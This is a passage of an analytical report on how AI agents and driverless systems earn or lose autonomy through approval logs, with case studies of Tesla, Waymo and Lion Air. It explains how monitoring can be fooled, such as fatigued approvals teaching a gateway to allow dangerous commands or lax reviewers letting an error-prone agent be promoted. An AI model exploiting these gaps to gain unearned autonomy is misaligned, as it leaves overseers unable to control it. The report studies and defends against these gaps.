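Suppose the thresholds are 0.10 and 0.90, and μ is 1.5. If the gateway has records of many similar cases and σ² is 0.25, the estimate is 0.91, so the action goes ahead. If it has few and σ² is 4, the estimate is 0.75, so the gateway asks for approval. A tool that nobody has used before also starts in the "ask" range.

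No public dataset follows one supervisor's decisions through a project, so Ou tested the gateway on a simulated supervisor with 18 tools. Each of six runs had 1,500 decisions, and the supervisor's tolerance changed abruptly halfway through. In the validation phase, the gateway decided 68 percent of actions without asking, and 97.3 percent of those decisions were correct. A version that learned about each tool separately was right 69 percent of the time. Over the two scored phases, the gateway asked 508 questions, compared with 940 if it had always asked.

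Ou also found that the gateway was slightly less accurate when it asked about the most uncertain actions than when it asked the same number of questions at random (76.5 percent against 78.4 percent). Once its uncertainty about a kind of action is low, the gateway stops asking, so it doesn't detect changes in the supervisor's tolerance. Ou suggests choosing questions partly by how old the evidence is. Occasional random questions would also help, and they would provide a small unbiased sample for an audit.

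Neither repair deals with supervisors who don't read the questions. The simulation counts a decision as correct if it matches the simulated supervisor's tolerance, and that supervisor never answers a prompt without reading it. In Anthropic's experiment, testers approved about 83 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and 95 percent after 50 or more prompts. If one supervisor behaved like this, a gateway with an upper threshold of 0.90 would learn from the early answers to ask about such commands, and from the late answers to allow them. Giving recent answers more weight would make this worse in long sessions. Ou intends the time factor to capture growing trust, but fatigue can also raise the approval rate over time.

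### A working agent with hard limits

*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a working coding agent that learns in a similar way. After each decision by the developer, the agent updates a simple statistical model with 13 features, including the size of the change and the number of earlier refusals. In the evaluation, an approval rate of at least 90 percent made the agent check in less often. The average Claude Code user approves 97 percent of prompts and would meet that threshold whether or not they read the prompts.

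The evaluation used invented approval histories and a single run of two small tasks. With a cautious developer's history, Hedwig asked about all four changes that a judge model marked as needing review, plus two others. With a permissive history, it asked four times when, according to the judge model, no question was necessary.

Some of those extra questions are a deliberate safeguard. Even after many approvals, Hedwig may ask before it reads a file for the first time or changes how other programs connect to the code. Developers can also set hard limits, such as never writing to a certain folder, and withdraw the agent's learned freedom in one area without resetting the rest. The hard limits are the strongest protection against careless approvals, because no number of approvals can loosen them. However, they only cover dangers that somebody anticipated, and the reason for using a log was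 to find the others.

### Promotion one skill at a time

Weber and Taneja use larger steps. Their agent has a separate level of autonomy for each skill, such as drafting replies to customers. It starts by only observing. It then writes drafts in isolation, and a person reviews all of them. Later, it prepares outputs that a person must approve before they take effect. At the top level, it acts alone under monitoring.

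To decide on a promotion, the system divides the agent's outputs into successive windows of equal size. The correction rate ρ is the share of outputs in a window that a person had to correct. Except for the first step up from observing, which needs only a person's permission, promotion requires all of the following:

- ρ is lower than it was three windows earlier.
- ρ is no higher than a fixed limit.
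- If a validated program for scoring quality is available, enough outputs in the window reach its minimum score.
- A person authorises the promotion.

If each window holds 50 outputs and the limit is 10 percent, a skill that needed 12, 9, 6 and then 4 corrections in successive windows would meet the first two conditions, because ρ fell from 24 to 8 percent.

Read literally, the first condition means the system would never promote a skill that needs no corrections, because its correction count can't fall below zero. A skill can also meet the condition by chance. If the true correction rate stays at 8 percent, a window of 50 will still have fewer corrections than the one three windows earlier about 43 percent of the time.

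A more serious problem, noted earlier for staged promotion in general, is that corrections may become rare because the reviewer has stopped checking. An agent might make mistakes in 20 percent of its outputs and never improve. If the reviewer catches 90 percent of the mistakes at first and 40 percent three windows later, the correction rate drops from 18 to 8 percent, and the agent qualifies for more autonomy.

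Human authorisation prevents this only if the person looks at something other than the correction rate, such as a fresh sample of the agent's work. The quality score could provide independent evidence, unless the scoring program learned from the same careless approvals. Weber and Taneja's small pilot had one model score another's answers but didn't test the promotion rule, so nobody knows how well these checks work together.

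Weber and Taneja also have the system demote a skill automatically if the correction rate rises too high or the inputs become too unfamiliar. This asymmetry between demotion and promotion is sensible because a needless demotion only adds some review, while a needless promotion can cause harm. But at the top level people step in only for exceptions, so mistakes may produce few corrections and the correction rate may never rise enough to trigger a demotion. The check for unfamiliar inputs still works without a reviewer, but it won't catch mistakes on familiar tasks.

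The planted test cases that Weber and Taneja recommend address the problem most directly, particularly if the operator uses the results to correct the rate. If a reviewer catches a share *d* of the planted mistakes, real mistakes are equally easy to spot, and the reviewer makes no needless corrections, the agent's error rate is about ρ/*d*. In the example, this gives 0.18/0.90 at the start and 0.08/0.40 at the end, or 20 percent both times, so the agent doesn't qualify.

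## Cases in which known failure spots were not flagged

Even an accurate log helps only if someone acts on it. In March 2018, a Tesla driver died at a spot where he had already corrected his car's steering several times. That October, a Lion Air jet crashed with a fault that another crew had overcome the day before. Waymo's robotaxis have since entered closed freeways and passed stopped school buses, and did both again after the company updated its software to prevent it. In each case, people knew about the failure, but the system kept or regained its autonomy in situations where it could fail again.

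### Mountain View, March 2018

On 23 March 2018, Walter Huang was driving south on Highway 101 in Mountain View, California. His Tesla Model X was on Autopilot, which controls the car's speed and steers it within its lane while the driver stays responsible. At an interchange where a paved wedge separates the through lanes from a left exit, the car moved left into the wedge and hit the crash cushion at the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 miles per hour. Witnesses pulled Huang out before flames engulfed the car, but he died in hospital.

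Huang's Tesla had steered towards the same spot on several earlier trips, and he had taken the wheel to stay in his lane, ABC7 News reported from the early findings of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Investigators found one such swerve from only days before the crash, according to The Nation Thailand's *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says*. Huang had told relatives that it kept happening there.

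The evidence of these overrides was in driving data and family conversations, and neither led to any limit on Autopilot at that interchange. It isn't clear whether anyone at Tesla looked at the data before the crash. An analyst who did might still have missed the pattern, because drivers often take over near exits to leave the freeway. Huang's corrections would have stood out only if the log had recorded that the car was heading for a barrier when he took the wheel.

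NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* gives the probable cause as Autopilot steering the car into the wedge because of the system's limitations, and Huang not responding because he was distracted, probably by a game on his phone, and relied too heavily on Autopilot. The report adds that Tesla's ineffective monitoring of driver engagement made it easier for him to become complacent.

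Tesla had blamed Huang after the crash, arguing that it could have happened only if he wasn't watching the road. His distraction explains why he didn't correct the last swerve, but not why the car swerved. A limit on Autopilot at that spot would have been useful because drivers get distracted. An alert might not have been enough, since someone absorbed in a game could miss it. A better limit would have made the car slow down well before the interchange unless the driver took the wheel.

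Knowing about a dangerous spot doesn't protect a driver for long. Suppose a car swerves there on 20 trips and the driver has a 95 percent chance of catching each swerve. If the trips are independent, the chance of catching all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent, so the driver will probably miss at least one. A miss is even more likely if each correction makes the driver more relaxed.

A second warning at the same barrier had been missed. Eleven days earlier, a Toyota Prius travelling at more than 75 miles per hour had hit the same crash cushion and left it useless, though the driver survived without major injuries, as Insurance Journal (2019) reported. The California Highway Patrol failed to report the damage, and the state's transport department had systemic problems completing such repairs on time. According to the NTSB, hitting the broken cushion made Huang's injuries more severe. Anyone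 could recognise the damage without software or statistics, so it only had to be reported and repaired.

### Waymo and closed freeways, 2026

The cars in Waymo's freeway cases had nobody at the wheel, so no driver could override them. On 11 April 2026, one of these cars drove past signs closing a ramp and into a construction zone on a freeway in Phoenix. Five more entered closed zones there on 19 April. The dates come from Waymo's chronology in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which the company filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency.

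On 20 April, an internal safety committee at Waymo began reviewing the six events. It restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars recognised and responded to freeway closures. The American Bazaar (2026) reported that this restriction applied to Phoenix.

On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into freeway lanes closed for construction. SFist (2026) reported that a rider who posted a video that week described a car speeding up among construction trucks on a closed freeway while police chased it. The next day Waymo suspended freeway driving everywhere, and on 8 June its safety board decided to recall 3,871 vehicles.

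The recall was a software update. Waymo told NHTSA that the new version recognised construction zones better, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car down when it might be inside one. The company also changed its procedures for avoiding planned closures and gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that entered one. The cars began returning to freeways on 25 June. Public freeway rides resumed on 29 July, starting in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

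The problem returned on 5 November, when three cars entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, another car tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding up traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. In *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), a DMV spokesperson told KQED that the cars kept entering construction zones despite the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents.

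Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and pointed out that nobody was hurt at the Highway 101 closure. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that, according to spokesperson Dana Gallagher, the company complied with the order and voluntarily extended the pause to its other markets while it evaluated the cars' performance. Freeway rides had been available in five areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Waymo kept testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. This is a sensible reduction in autonomy, and it lets someone override the car again and create a record.

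The 16 known entries in 2026 happened on only four days, which gives some support to the word "isolated". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1547* (2026) groups the 13 from April and May as one incident. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same closure, so the 16 entries are probably closer to four independent observations. But the shared software also makes each mistake more dangerous, because one confusing closure can send several cars towards the same road crew.

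The DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before it lifts the ban. Ordinary freeway driving would provide almost no such proof, since most of it involves neither. By the rule of three, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters with closures, without a car entering any of them, to show that fewer than one encounter in 1,000 ends with a car in the work zone. Repeated encounters with the same closure would count for less.

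### Marking a place and marking a condition

Waymo's first limit applied only to Phoenix, but the fault involved closed freeways and could recur wherever crews closed a lane or ramp. Within a month, the cars made the same kind of mistake in another state.

Override logs make this error more likely because location is usually the easiest part of a situation to record. The software can store coordinates automatically, but someone may have to watch the video to discover that every takeover happened beside traffic cones.

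The choice has a large effect on both cost and safety. Suppose a company runs 10,000 driverless freeway trips a week in each of five cities. One trip in 100 meets a closure, and the car wrongly enters 2 percent of the closures it meets, so there are ten entries a week. The company could limit autonomy in several ways:

| Driverless trips that the company gives up | Trips affected per week | Entries prevented, out of 10 |
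|---|---|---|
| Freeway trips in one city | 10,000 | 2 |
| All freeway trips | 50,000 | 10 |
| Trips through closures on road agencies' lists, if the lists include 70 percent of closures | 350 | 7 |
| Trips through closures that the car recognises | 490 | 0 |

The last row assumes that the car enters only the closures it fails to recognise. A rule to hand over at closures would then prevent none of these entries, because the car wouldn't detect the closures that should trigger the rule. Someone else has to supply their locations. Waymo's procedures for planned closures appear to do this, but they can't help with a lane that a crew closes without notice.

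A condition can also be too narrow. In Phoenix the cars missed signs at closed ramps, and in the Bay Area in May they drove between cones from an open lane into a closed one. A rule written in April about signs at ramps would not have covered the cones. The company also gave a broader explanation for May, saying that the cars had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

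Marking a place can help even when nobody knows the cause of the failures there. At Mountain View, a limit at that one interchange could have saved Huang even if no engineer understood why the car swerved. But if something about the road layout caused the swerve, other left exits might have been dangerous too, and the limit wouldn't have protected drivers there.

An operator should therefore mark the place at once, as a temporary measure. Until it understands the cause, it should decide how far to extend the limit based partly on how much harm a mistake could do. Waymo's suspension in May kept its cars off every freeway for 37 days, although most freeway trips probably encountered no closure. This was expensive but much safer than another single-city limit.

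### School buses in Austin

Drivers in Texas must stop and wait when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm to let children on or off. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars in Austin repeatedly drove past stopped buses. The school district's buses carry cameras that film such violations. The footage goes automatically to a contractor, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. Because nobody in the cars could override them, the best record of these failures came from outside Waymo.

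Waymo traced the behaviour to software it had broadly deployed in mid-September. Its cars already had a feature to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The new version changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. A car could now stop correctly for a school bus, conclude that it was in the bus's way, and drive on while the stop arm was still out. Waymo's own monitoring found the first known case, which occurred on 22 September, according to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Engineers identified the cause in October, and Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November.

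On 20 November, the district's lawyers sent Waymo a letter titled *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (Austin ISD, 2025). They counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. Five happened after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. In one of these, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law.

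In an email four days later, NHTSA asked Waymo whether it had stopped or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The district told Reuters that Waymo had refused, and that another of its cars had passed a loading bus on 1 December (Claims Journal, 2025, *NHTSA Probing Reports of Waymos Illegally Passing School Buses 19 Times*). Waymo then filed a recall for 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the fix. It reported no collisions and said the mid-November updates had made its cars better than human drivers in this respect (Fox 7 Austin, *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars*).

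The five violations after 5 November aren't strong evidence that the fix failed, because some of those cars may not have received it yet. The one on 1 December is better evidence, since every car had the update by then.

The district's proposed boundary used the time of day as a proxy for the presence of stopped school buses. It would have worked even if the cars couldn't recognise a stopped bus, but it would have taken them off the road for more than eight hours a day. Waymo could reasonably object that some passengers would switch to human drivers, who also pass school buses. Its chief safety officer claimed that Waymo's cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, as Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But that claim covers pedestrians in general, and comparing behaviour around school buses would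 require knowing how many stopped buses Waymo's cars and human drivers each meet and what share they pass.

A narrower limit might have satisfied both sides. The district knows its routes and timetables, so Waymo could have avoided streets with bus stops for a few minutes around each scheduled pick-up. The limit would have missed some late buses, but the cars could have kept driving elsewhere in the city.

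The later incidents show another weakness in handing decisions to people. According to preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus on East Oltorf Street on the morning of 12 January 2026. The car then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan to check whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus.

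In this case the car deferred to a human at the right moment, but the human made the wrong decision. An override log would contain no entry for it, because the human approved what the car did next. Worse, a system that learned from the human's answer would treat a bus with its stop arms out as safe to pass.

Another violation occurred on 25 March, according to Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026). In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents the agency identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

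These statements are compatible. The fix could have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them happened after it. Suppose there were 40 incidents in the nine weeks before the fix and 60 in the next 30 school weeks. The weekly rate would have fallen from 4.4 to 2, and if the fleet was growing, the rate per car would have fallen by a larger percentage. Even so, two violations a week would be a good reason to limit the cars' autonomy around school buses.

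Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault it repaired. The district counted its 19 violations from camera footage rather than citations, so the 12 can't be subtracted from the 19, but some of the cars probably passed buses for other reasons. The mistaken answer in January was certainly a different problem. A software fix removes only one cause of failure. An operator who can't yet explain every failure should therefore keep the limit on autonomy for a while after installing the fix, because the limit applies to the situation whatever the cause.

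### Lion Air, October 2018

Airlines have long kept maintenance logs so that engineers and the next crew can learn about faults. In October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX 8 flew from Denpasar to Jakarta with a serious fault. The stick shaker, which vibrates the controls to warn of a stall, came on at take-off and stayed on for the whole flight. Arab News reported that the pilots used switches to shut off an automated anti-stall system and flew the plane manually. Indonesian investigators later concluded that the plane wasn't airworthy and that the crew should have broken off the flight.

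After landing, the pilots reported the malfunction to engineers, who ran several checks and cleared the plane to fly again. The crew's written entry reportedly left out the stick shaker and their use of the switches, probably the most useful facts for the engineers and the next crew.

On 29 October, another crew took off from Jakarta in the same plane. According to Code7700, the cockpit recorder captured their briefing about the route, the weather and a broken direction finder, but no discussion of the problem in the log. The automated system pushed the nose down while the captain tried to raise it, and neither pilot appears to have tried to disable the electric trim. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's page *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*, the plane hit the Java Sea about 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

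The danger may have looked smaller because the first crew's plane arrived and nobody was hurt. A log entry recording what the pilots did to keep control would have made it much clearer that they had only just avoided an accident.

This fault was tied to one aircraft rather than to a place or a condition such as bad weather. According to The Jakarta Post (2018), investigators found at least six malfunctions on the plane's flights since 26 October, and one investigator said that any plane with recurring problems in a short time should get "special treatment" before it flies again. Lion Air's president director denied that the plane had been having problems. The investigator's proposal amounts to a threshold for the number of recent problems on each aircraft. The operator of a robot fleet could similarly take one robot with a faulty camera out of autonomous service without closing any crossings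 to the others.

### Where each warning was lost

The table breaks the four cases into seven warnings, because some cases contain more than one.

| Warning | Who knew | Where the evidence was | How the warning was lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla swerving at Mountain View | The driver and his relatives | Driving data and conversations | Nobody used the earlier takeovers to limit Autopilot there |
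| Broken crash cushion at Mountain View | The Highway Patrol | At the roadside | The Highway Patrol didn't report the damage |
| Waymo entering closures in Phoenix | Waymo | The company's incident reviews | Waymo limited driving in one city, and the fault appeared in another |
| Waymo entering closures in the Bay Area in May | Waymo and regulators | The recall filing | Waymo lifted the suspension after a fix that didn't fully work |
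| Waymo passing buses in 2025 | The school district, Waymo and NHTSA | Bus cameras and Waymo's monitoring | Waymo relied on a software fix and kept driving during school hours |
| Waymo stopping for a bus in January 2026 | Nobody, although the car asked for help | The car's request to a remote assistant | The assistant gave the wrong answer |
| Lion Air's anti-stall system | The previous crew | The maintenance log and a report to engineers | The entry reportedly left out key facts, and the next crew apparently didn't discuss it |

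A human overrode the machine only in the Tesla swerves and the Lion Air fault. An override log would have been nearly empty for the Waymo incidents, even though the company, the school district and the regulators had plenty of other evidence. Operators of driverless systems therefore need to collect complaints, camera footage and road crew reports as well as any intervention records.

Most of these losses also occur after a failure has been logged. Someone then has to read the entry, recognise a pattern, set a wide enough limit, and keep it until there is evidence that the problem has gone. If each of these four steps succeeds 80 percent of the time, only about 41 percent of recorded patterns will lead to a lasting and adequate limit. Improving the log's accuracy wouldn't raise that figure much if the operator's weakest step is deciding how far a limit should extend.

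### The spots that never made the news

These cases became public because something went badly wrong, so nobody can use them to estimate how often a flag would have been useful. Suppose a carmaker finds 1,000 places where drivers took over at least three times in a month, and serious crashes later happen at two of them. In hindsight, flagging those two places looks obviously right. But the other 998 had no serious crash even though they weren't flagged either, and the carmaker might have had no way to tell beforehand which places would have one.

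Whether all 1,000 flags are worthwhile depends on how much disruption they cause. If a flag only makes the car slow down and check that the driver is paying attention, preventing two crashes may justify 998 unnecessary flags. If each flag closes a stretch of freeway to driverless cars, the disruption is much greater, and some of the people who lose their rides will travel in more dangerous ways.

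Successful flags are even harder to find in case reports. If an operator restricts a robot at a dangerous crossing and nobody gets hurt, there is no accident to investigate. Waymo's chronology lists no further entries in Phoenix between the April restriction and the May suspension, but this doesn't prove the restriction prevented any, because Phoenix might have had no confusing closures that month.

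To estimate the benefit of limits, a researcher would have to select places by their override records before knowing what happened there, then follow all of them, including those where nothing goes wrong. If the operator introduced limits in a random order, the places without limits yet would provide a comparison. At rates as low as two serious crashes per 1,000 places, the researcher would need many thousands of places or have to count near misses instead. For dangers as clear as Huang's swerves, an operator shouldn't wait for such a study before setting a limit.
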